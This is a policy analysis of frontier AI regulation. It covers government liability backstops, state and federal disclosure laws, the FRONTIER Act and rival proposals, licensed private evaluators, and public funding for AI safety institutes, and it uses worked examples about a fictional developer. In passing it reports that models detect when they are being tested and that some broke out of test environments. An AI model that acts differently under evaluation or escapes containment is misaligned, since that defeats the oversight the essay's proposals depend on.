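Hindustan Times reported in October that "some industry officials" wanted a liability backstop from the American government, but did not name them or describe their terms. Trout and colleagues made the clearest signed proposal in July. Its contributors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither most of the contributors nor their employers necessarily endorsed all of it.

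Under the proposal, private companies would bear the first losses and the government would cover the excess. In return, the government could demand security measures, transparency and contributions to the cost, but the proposal does not say how strict these conditions should be. Officials might also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. No private tester could produce these scores. Insurers and brokers would benefit from a guarantee that made their own share of the coverage safer to sell.

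CSIS wants Congress to design a backstop now but wait for better loss data before putting it into effect. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private inspectors for AI, sponsored the research. CSIS adds that if private insurers turn out to cope, the guarantee would never pay out and so would cost nothing. The government would spend no cash in that case, but a free guarantee can make developers less careful even in years when nobody claims.

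The earlier debate about cyberattacks suggests how interest groups would shape the terms. Lloyd's of London, which has its own emergency fund, asked for a narrow guarantee. An association of corporate risk managers wanted one that covered every part of the economy. Security companies recommended that the government require the kinds of products they sold.

A backstop pays victims, whereas a limit on liability only reduces what the developer owes them, but people often confuse the two in political arguments. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*). OpenAI also called for a single federal framework, according to Quartz (2026).

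In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress to refuse the liability exemption he said AI companies were asking for. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* notes that the recent plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sought only a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Future of Life Institute (2026) went further than Bessent with a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable and cancel contracts that pass the cost to their customers.

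### Guarantee first, or safety rules first?

For nuclear power and space launch, Congress created a licensing system a few years before it offered a guarantee. For oil spills, it passed the safety rules and the fund together. Only the terrorism guarantee came without safety rules for the people it protected, and it is also the scheme where Trout and colleagues report moral hazard. Four cases cannot prove much, but they don't support guaranteeing losses first and regulating later.

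The order also affects bargaining. Suppose a guarantee is worth $300 million a year to Alder because it reassures customers and lenders. The government wants safety tests and inspections that would cost Alder $200 million a year. If the government offers both as a package, Alder gains $100 million a year and accepts. If it grants the guarantee first, Alder has $200 million a year to gain from blocking the rules. The government could threaten to withdraw the guarantee, but that threat weakens once hospitals and banks depend on Alder's model.

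A legislature that can impose the rules does not need Alder's consent. But the US Congress has struggled to pass any AI safety law, and a guarantee may be one of the few things it can offer that developers want.

Without a state guarantee, a $50 billion cyberattack would leave victims $39.5 billion short, because Alder and its insurer could pay only $10.5 billion. If the victims included hospitals and thousands of small businesses, the government would be under great pressure to help, and Trout argues that it cannot credibly promise not to. Taxpayers therefore already bear some of the risk from frontier AI, but developers pay nothing for this protection and accept no conditions in return.

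How much this encourages carelessness depends on whom the government rescues. Alder's shareholders lose everything if the government compensates victims after Alder has gone bankrupt, but they keep at least some of their investment if it keeps Alder in business with cheap loans or public contracts. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) speculates, without direct evidence, that developers are preparing to be rescued in this second way, as companies too important to fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a disaster might also turn the public against the industry and make a rescue less likely.

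These arguments favour granting a guarantee and imposing safety rules at the same time. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls for a package of licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and financial backstops before frontier developers sell shares to the public.

CSIS's preference for waiting is reasonable for ordinary AI failures, since a few years of claims would make pricing more accurate, but less so for catastrophes. Thousands of reports about faulty invoices are little help in estimating the chance of a $1 trillion loss, and a government that waited for data on such losses would get it only after a disaster. The government can already decide who certifies an event, which companies contribute and what they must do to qualify.

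### Can the state pay victims without capping liability?

The nuclear scheme combines a promise to victims with a cap on operators' liability, but a state could offer either without the other. Suppose Alder could spend $100 million on a precaution that halves the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, reducing expected harm by $250 million. The table shows how much Alder itself would save under four arrangements, ignoring its private insurance premium.

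| Arrangement | What Alder saves by taking the precaution |
|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, up to its $10bn of assets | $50m |
| Liability capped at $4bn, free state guarantee | $20m |
| Liability capped at $4bn, with a fee that matches the state's risk | $168m |
| No cap, with a fee that matches the state's risk | $248m |

Ordinary liability gives Alder too little incentive to take the precaution, and a cap with a free guarantee weakens that incentive further. A fee that matches the risk makes the precaution worthwhile for Alder, and works better without a cap. The state can pay victims immediately and then recover what it can from Alder, as the oil spill fund does.

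If officials cannot estimate the risk well enough to set the fee, they will have to directly require developers to take the precaution. A developer's failure to comply should not reduce what victims receive, because a guarantee that covered only compliant companies' models would leave people unpaid after disasters that careless companies cause.

A liability cap weakens deterrence most when the developer is rich. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. A $20 billion cap would be about 1% of that, so shareholders who might otherwise lose their whole investment after a catastrophe would risk losing little of it to lawsuits.

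The original case for a liability cap was that nobody would invest in nuclear power without one, but frontier AI has no shortage of investors. *Catastrophic Liability* offers a different reason, which is that a cap could reward developers for adopting certified safety practices, although it acknowledges that capping liability does not limit the harm. This could work if the certificate were hard to earn and developers could easily lose it. Under the oil spill law, a company loses its cap if it breaks a federal safety rule. That condition would suit frontier AI, but Congress has not yet passed the safety rules it would depend on.

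## When are mandatory rules needed from the start?

Most governments still have to decide whether to write binding safety rules for frontier AI now or wait until lighter measures have failed.

The case for writing mandatory rules now rests on four premises: some of the harm is irreversible, the developer responsible could not pay for it, a single careless developer can cause it, and binding rules take years to put in place. If all four are true, a government that waits for a pledge or a lawsuit to fail will start drafting rules after the disaster it wanted to prevent.

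### Do the premises hold?

Nobody can undo an epidemic or recall published model weights, but most AI failures can be reversed. Irreversibility therefore supports early mandates for only a few kinds of harm. Compulsory delay can also do irreversible harm. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a month. Delaying it three months for a test would then lead to 3,000 deaths. The test would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of an epidemic that kills a million people by more than 0.3 percentage points. It can't do that if it misses the danger, which is a real possibility now that models often recognise when they are being tested.

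The premise about unpayable damages is stronger. Even a developer with an enormous valuation probably couldn't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, because most of its market value is the profit that investors expect it to make, and the disaster would probably destroy that expectation too. A fee that matched the risk could replace a mandate, but officials would need to know the probability of disaster to set it. Requiring a precaution directly takes less information. For example, a $100 million precaution is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss by more than one in 10,000, and experts who disagree tenfold about the danger might still agree that it does.

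Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff makes a similar point, blaming "a collective action problem" across the industry (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

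The premise that one careless developer can undo the precautions of the others holds for deliberate misuse and for models that escape and spread, but not for most accidents. If five of six developers stop their models from helping with pathogens, a determined novice can use the sixth developer's model. But if the danger is a faulty update that disrupts hospitals, and the six have equal shares of the market, five careful developers remove five-sixths of the risk. Where the premise holds, it also creates a problem for national mandates, because the careless developer may be in another country.

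Mandatory rules take a long time, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes legislators as slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The frontier AI law that New York's governor signed in December 2025 takes effect in January 2027. Agreeing on standards and training people to apply them takes years, but an emergency power to stop a model can start almost at once.

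Together, the premises support early mandatory rules for a narrow class of risks, mainly biological misuse, severe cyberattacks and loss of control. They also support passing a law early, even if its detailed standards come later, because the regulator can hire staff and collect test results in the meantime.

### What the law requires now

American law on frontier AI consists almost entirely of duties to disclose, as the table shows. These require a developer to tell others what it does about a risk, whereas a duty to be safe would require it to take adequate measures against it.

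| Law | When it applies | What developers must document or report | What they must do about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, critical incidents | Follow their own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Follow their own framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly outside audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus the audit | Follow their own framework |
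| EU, AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Technical documentation, serious incidents | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model against theft |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American dates come from Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide for developers and their customers, which also notes that Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

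Suppose Alder publishes a framework under which it will test whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, and will release the model if its managers consider the risk acceptable. The test finds that the model does give such help, but the managers accept the risk and release it. Alder has followed its framework, so it has complied with California's law on this point, and an Illinois auditor who checked only for compliance would have to agree.

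New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

The EU's act goes further by requiring developers of models that pose systemic risk to reduce that risk as well as describe it. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

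A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the act. Developers that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, subject to the Commission's scrutiny. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused and has to show compliance another way. How much safety the act requires in practice will depend on whether the Commission is willing to reject a developer's criteria.

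Penalties must also be large enough to deter violations. In the earlier example of Alder and its rival Birch, a developer that gains $30 million by skipping a test will comply only if it expects to be fined more than that. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The state laws could also miss some very large harms. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the laws count harm as catastrophic only if it comes from a single incident. If a model helped 30 gangs steal $100 million each in separate incidents, the $3 billion total would not count as catastrophic.

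### How Washington stopped models without a new law

In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI called the result a de facto licensing scheme. In an executive order that month, President Trump had asked only for voluntary testing, and Congress had passed no statute on frontier models.

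Officials stopped a leading model in the same season they became worried about it, which is evidence that governments do not always act too slowly. But no frontier AI law specified what danger justified a suspension, what a developer had to show to end it, or how the developer could appeal. The administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. There is no evidence in these accounts that that dispute influenced the June suspension, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot easily rule it out.

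A Carnegie Endowment researcher quoted by Capitol Releases supports outside evaluation partly to build capacity beyond "exec branch scrambles". Without a mandate, developers may therefore face improvised restrictions rather than freedom to release models. That gives them their own reason to want a law, though not necessarily a strict one.

### What three proposals would compel

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Anthropic showed lawmakers its own draft bill in October. At the end of November, Amodei published a broader outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

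| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must do | Publish frameworks, report incidents, undergo yearly audits and, if very large, hire a licensed evaluator | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo regular outside evaluation | Assess risks before training as well as release, test models, admit evaluators with employee-like access, and wait 60 to 90 days before a stronger model helps build its successor |
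| Who evaluates | Private bodies with a Commerce Department licence | Private bodies that register with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or licensed private bodies |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The government |
| On what grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Capabilities above a set limit without matching safeguards |
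| State laws | No new state duties on the same subjects | Overrides some | States may be stricter |

The details come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), CNA, InfoCom and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

Suppose Alder's tests show that its new model gives a novice expert-level help with a pathogen, but nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the risk was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order, then a 90-day final order that could be renewed only with new findings. Alder could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under Amodei's outline, the dangerous capability and the missing safeguard would be enough to justify intervention.

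The proposals therefore differ most in what happens when the risk is uncertain. If the government must prove that a disaster is imminent before it can intervene, a model with uncertain risks can go ahead. This is the wrong default for heavy-tailed risks, because a model can be on the market for years with a small yearly chance of contributing to an enormous loss, without that loss looking imminent on any particular day.

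Both bills would also remove powers that the government may now have. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bars every other agency from suspending a model. A new statute can leave the government with a clearer procedure but less able to stop a model than it was in June 2026.

### How safe is safe enough?

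The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives evaluators a standard to apply. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

Suppose Alder's model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the evaluator values the catastrophe's losses at $1 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. If the evaluator values them at $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. The result depends on the estimated losses, which are harder to establish from evidence than the benefits or the probability.

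The test also compares totals, so Alder's model passes even without a $1 billion precaution that would halve the $10 billion of expected harm, for a net gain to society of $4 billion. A better test would compare the cost of each further precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, as Shavell's model of liability does.

The bill gives larger developers more duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and disclose critical incidents. Frameworks and audits are required only of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. The evaluator requirement applies only above $5 billion in revenue and with at least $10 billion of spending. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on training but had no revenue would therefore avoid the audit and evaluator requirements. Anthropic's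 proposal would cover that laboratory. It applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act has much stronger penalties than California's law. It allows up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer that gained $30 million by skipping a required step could owe more than that after 31 days.

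### Has any of this advanced?

Congress has passed none of it. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that the pieces of his AI package could be combined for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Instead, on 19 November, Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised bill that would preserve stricter state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

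Anthropic's draft remains a private document and Amodei's outline is an essay, but two stronger bills have since appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act, which it describes as having no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards. It could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

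The new Congress that meets in January 2027 will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

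Wiblin thinks both parties would probably support tighter export controls on China and a duty to protect model weights from theft. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reporting to Congress and "kill switches", which let a company shut its system down. If he is right, Congress may require developers to protect their models from theft before it requires them to make the models safe to release.

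### Licensed private evaluators

Governments short of experts could leave evaluation to private bodies. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea as "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve it. Every regulated company must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcome.

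Licensing private regulators works best where the government can observe outcomes. It could license private regulators of self-driving cars and judge them by the number of crashes. For engineered pathogens, twenty years without an outbreak would show very little about whether a private regulator was effective, so the government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes some of the expertise the scheme was meant to spare it from needing.

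*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, proposes a scheme that developers could choose to join in return for protection from lawsuits over misuse. But this protection is worth most to companies with a lot to lose in court, and less to a developer that one disaster would bankrupt anyway. The scheme would therefore tend to attract developers that are already deterred by liability and miss some that are not, which is a serious weakness if a single careless developer could cause a disaster.

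The FRONTIER Act makes evaluation compulsory for the largest developers, but they can still choose their evaluator. Suppose a strict evaluator would delay Alder's release by two months, at a cost of $400 million, and a lenient one by two weeks, at a cost of $100 million. Alder would save $300 million by hiring the lenient one. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That does not solve the problem, because Alder can pay the same fee for a pass or a fail and still hire a different evaluator next year.

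The bill relies mainly on the threat that an evaluator will lose its licence. The government must revoke the licence if models the evaluator verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. The evaluator can keep its licence by showing that it reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. This gives evaluators a good reason to put their doubts in writing. Fathom, which campaigns for licensed evaluators, considers revocation central to the design.

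However, an evaluator loses its licence only if somebody discovers the fault. Suppose leniency earns an evaluator an extra $30 million a year and its licence is worth $300 million. If only a disaster would expose the leniency, and the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, the evaluator's expected loss is $3 million a year. If government experts recheck enough of its work to have a 20% chance of catching it, the expected loss rises to $60 million, and leniency no longer pays.

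Evidence from other industries supports this worry. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings failed. In Gujarat, India, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the auditors who measure pollution from factories. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

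The same changes would be easy to write into the FRONTIER Act, which now relies on conflict-of-interest rules, licensing and an annual report to Congress on whether evaluators are independent. But assessing a model is harder than measuring smoke, so rechecks would need people as skilled as the evaluators.

ARI argues that the government must supply evaluators until an independent market for assurance develops, because none exists yet. Otherwise, a rule could require AI developers to hire evaluators when none are available.

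### The case against early mandates

A panel organised by RAND, an American research institute, came close to recommending a lightest-first rule. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. They used the Delphi method, which lets panel members reconsider their views between rounds in light of the group's answers.

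The experts were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible. They were most hopeful about incentives to find and disclose risks and about voluntary safety standards, and least hopeful about mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. By the end, they had become more sceptical that most of the measures were feasible, and they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

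The panel's ratings deserve weight because it considered catastrophic harm specifically and still did not favour mandates. But experts may give a measure a low rating because they think it would not work or because they think Congress would not pass it, and only the first is a reason for a legislature to reject it. The panel was also small, and its ratings are opinions rather than evidence of what each measure achieved. It met before California passed SB 53, before Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their safety frameworks later that spring, and before models broke out of test environments in 2026. The same experts might now have less confidence in voluntary standards and expect more from government, though their forecast about Congress has been right so far.

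A more direct objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. One worry is that big developers will support costly rules to keep out smaller rivals. The federal proposals limit that danger by exempting smaller companies from the most expensive duties. Weak rules that make the industry look safe are a greater danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, warn that Amodei's plan might let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

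Anthropic's record shows why critics are suspicious. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing, including for the risk that AI automates its own development, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that states should keep full authority unless a strong federal law replaced their laws. But its October draft would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block only models that posed an imminent disaster. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. After Amodei's November essay, Bullock argued that people should judge the company by its lobbying.

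Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. We would expect this gap if the company would accept a short delay alone but a long one only if its rivals had to accept it too.

The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to keep developers from writing the standards or choosing who evaluates them. It is a weaker reason to prefer voluntary commitments, because developers control those completely. It is also a reason to keep other safeguards. ARI and Amodei both say that a developer that complies with the new rules should still be liable in court, so a weak standard would not protect it from every claim.

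Rules can also become obsolete. If a 2024 law had required a particular test, models might now recognise that test. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing evaluators instead of fixing technical standards in law. An evaluator whose methods become outdated would lose its licence. But the bill is less flexible about which models it covers. Officials may raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model below the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

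In an estimate of regulation's cost, the chief economist of the trade group CCIA calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, whereas a frontier mandate would apply to a handful of developers.

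Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer, because it follows from the premise that one careless developer is enough to cause harm. Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules. If a Chinese developer released an equally capable model without safeguards, an American mandate would have delayed American companies without keeping such a model from the novice.

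How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the best foreign model is nine months behind. A mandate that keeps American models from helping with pathogens then gives governments up to nine months to prepare tests and vaccines before an unguarded model of the same ability appears. A three-month delay for testing would leave American developers six months ahead. If the lead were only two months, the same delay would put them behind. Amodei therefore wants to combine safety rules with a ban on shipping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to end remote access to data centres from China. These restrictions might preserve the lead, but they could also make it harder to agree on safety rules with the Chinese government, and only such an agreement would bind developers there.

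Some mandates would help an American developer keep its lead. A duty to protect model weights would make it harder for a foreign rival to catch up by stealing them. In the study of the 2023 White House commitments, companies showed less evidence of keeping their promise on weight security than of keeping any other.

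## What should public money pay for without waiting for markets?

A law can require developers to test their models, but current tests are less reliable than they look because models often detect that they are being tested. Better tests require research that no single company has enough reason to fund.

AI safety research is a public good because everyone can use it, whether or not they paid, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company bears the full cost of its precautions but captures only part of the benefit. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that companies invest too little in ideas because others can copy them. A company could keep a safety technique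 secret, but its rivals' models would then be less safe than they could be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that basic safety research has large upfront costs and concludes that public grants "remain essential".

### Techniques need funding, containment needs rules

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that the problem of providing a public good depends on how people's efforts combine. With a best-shot good, only the most successful effort counts, so one laboratory that finds a vaccine can serve everyone. A flood wall is a weakest-link good because it fails at its lowest point, so the worst effort determines the result.

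A safety technique is close to a best-shot good. Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, and five rivals would each save $50 million if someone invented a reliable way to stop AI agents breaking into outside systems. The research costs $80 million. Together the six would save $300 million, but none will pay $80 million to save $50 million. If the research cost only $40 million, each could profit by paying for it but would do better still if a rival paid, so each may wait. A government can end the wait by funding the research and publishing the result.

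Preventing the theft of a dangerous model is closer to a weakest-link good, because thieves can target whichever developer has the worst security. Suppose better security would save each of the six companies $50 million, but only if all of them upgrade. Five can upgrade for $20 million each, but the sixth has older systems and would have to pay $80 million. It refuses, so the other five have no reason to upgrade. Upgrading all six would cost $180 million and save them $300 million, not counting the harm to the public that it would prevent. A legal duty on all six to upgrade would help, while grants to the five careful companies would not.

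The government could also pay the sixth company a little over $30 million to upgrade. That would work in this example, but it would reward the company with the worst security and encourage others to exaggerate their costs. A subsidy makes more sense for a public hospital that cannot afford to defend itself against cyberattacks.

The number of participants also matters, as Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If six research teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding a technique, the chance that at least one succeeds is 74%, and with twelve teams it rises to 93%. If six developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping a dangerous model contained, the chance that all of them do is also about 74%, but with twelve developers it falls to 54%. A government therefore has good reason to fund several research teams and to worry about each additional developer of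 dangerous models.

Economic theory supports early funding for techniques more strongly than early mandates for containment. Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls furthest short for best-shot goods and does better for weakest-link goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. People gain less by shirking when their own failure would ruin the result for everyone, including themselves. If all six developers could upgrade for $20 million, each would have reason to do so as long as it trusted the others to do the same.

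But in Varian's model, the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of safety for everyone. Frontier developers differ in wealth, caution and nationality, so the least motivated one may do very little. Even if developers were identical, each would consider only its own losses, and an epidemic would mostly harm other people.

Varian also finds that strict liability generally fails for weakest-link goods, and that courts need a standard of due care. But the victims in his model are the participants themselves, who have no reason to be careful if they expect full compensation. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders with no AI model to contain, so his finding is only a limited objection to Weil's plan for strict liability. It is a better argument for a common security standard, which would also let each developer know what to expect from the others.

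The Cascade puts public money last, which is a mistake for both kinds of good. This order would delay research that companies predictably underfund, and its last step would offer money for a containment problem that needs a rule. The two goods are also connected, because a publicly funded technique protects people from a careless developer's model only if that developer uses it.

Some defences work no matter how careless AI developers are. Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak whether the pathogen's maker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Vaccines and repairs to widely used software have the same advantage. A national mandate cannot bind foreign developers, so governments should fund these defences early, even where a mandate is in force.

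### What governments spend

Britain publishes the clearest budget. Its science department, DSIT (2025), allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain existing operations. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement does not give a period, but spread over four years the money would add £30 million a year.

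The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed CAISSI. It received $10 million in each financial year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its current annual funding at $11 million and describe a request to raise it to $28 million in 2027.

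| Public spending | Amount | Period or status |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m | 2025/26 |
| UK AI Security Institute, earlier plan | £60m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| UK AI Security Institute, new money | £120m | Announced October 2026 |
| UK biosecurity, including a £100m laboratory | £165m | Announced October 2026 |
| UK cyber defence and a centre for finding software flaws | £130m | Announced October 2026 |
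| US CAISI | $10m a year | 2024 to 2026 |
| US CAISI, requested | $28m | 2027, not enacted |

techUK's *Budget Bytes*, from a technology trade association, adds the new British security measures up to more than £415 million. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the same Budget gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

Public grants for outside researchers are smaller. The British institute has a £5 million fund that gives up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund that began with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities.

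Frontier developers don't publish comparable totals for their safety spending, so outsiders can't tell how much public money adds. Even a developer just large enough to need a licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI in total, more than 300 times CAISI's budget. Most of that, though, would go to building models rather than making them safe.

The American government can fund AI when it wants to. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, 500 times CAISI's yearly budget (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

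Free riding would produce this imbalance between the two countries, because Britain pays for tests that also protect Americans. But there is no evidence that American officials kept CAISI small for that reason. Blomquist and colleagues note that a powerful country may gain enough from a public good to pay for it alone, and the United States seems a good candidate because most of the leading developers are based there. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests sharing the cost through an international Safety Project with its own engineers, computing power and access to models.

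### Evaluators have to come before audits

Even if private firms do the audits, the government needs its own experts to license those firms and recheck their work. It also needs secure computers where it can test a dangerous model without the model escaping or being stolen.

Suppose a law requires audits of 20 models a year, and each audit takes six people two months, or one person-year. The agency needs 20 trained evaluators and has five. It can hire five more each year, and each needs a year's training. If it starts hiring when the law takes effect, it will need three years before it can audit every model. Starting three years earlier would cost $15 million, at $500,000 per person per year. If the law is late, that money still pays for useful work, because the evaluators can test models that developers submit voluntarily.

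Real recruitment may be slower. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to join the government for temporary "tours of duty". A Senate bill would make it easier to hire AI experts and would set up test facilities at the national laboratories, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version passed a committee in 2024, so the effort has already taken two years.

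Budgets also cause delay. The American financial year began on 1 October 2026, but on 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working on a draft of the bill that funds CAISI's parent department. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored a House bill giving CAISI $20 million a year, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need.

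The difference in capacity already seems to affect results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their leading models in 2026 list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This is a rough measure, since CAISI may have reported problems privately. Transformer also considers CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington.

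CAISI also lacks independence and authority, which a larger budget would not fix. The White House removed a new director after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By November it had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Unpublished test results may still help officials make decisions, but other developers and researchers cannot learn from them. Public funding should therefore come with a duty to publish, except where the details would help an attacker.

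### When public money is wasted or harmful

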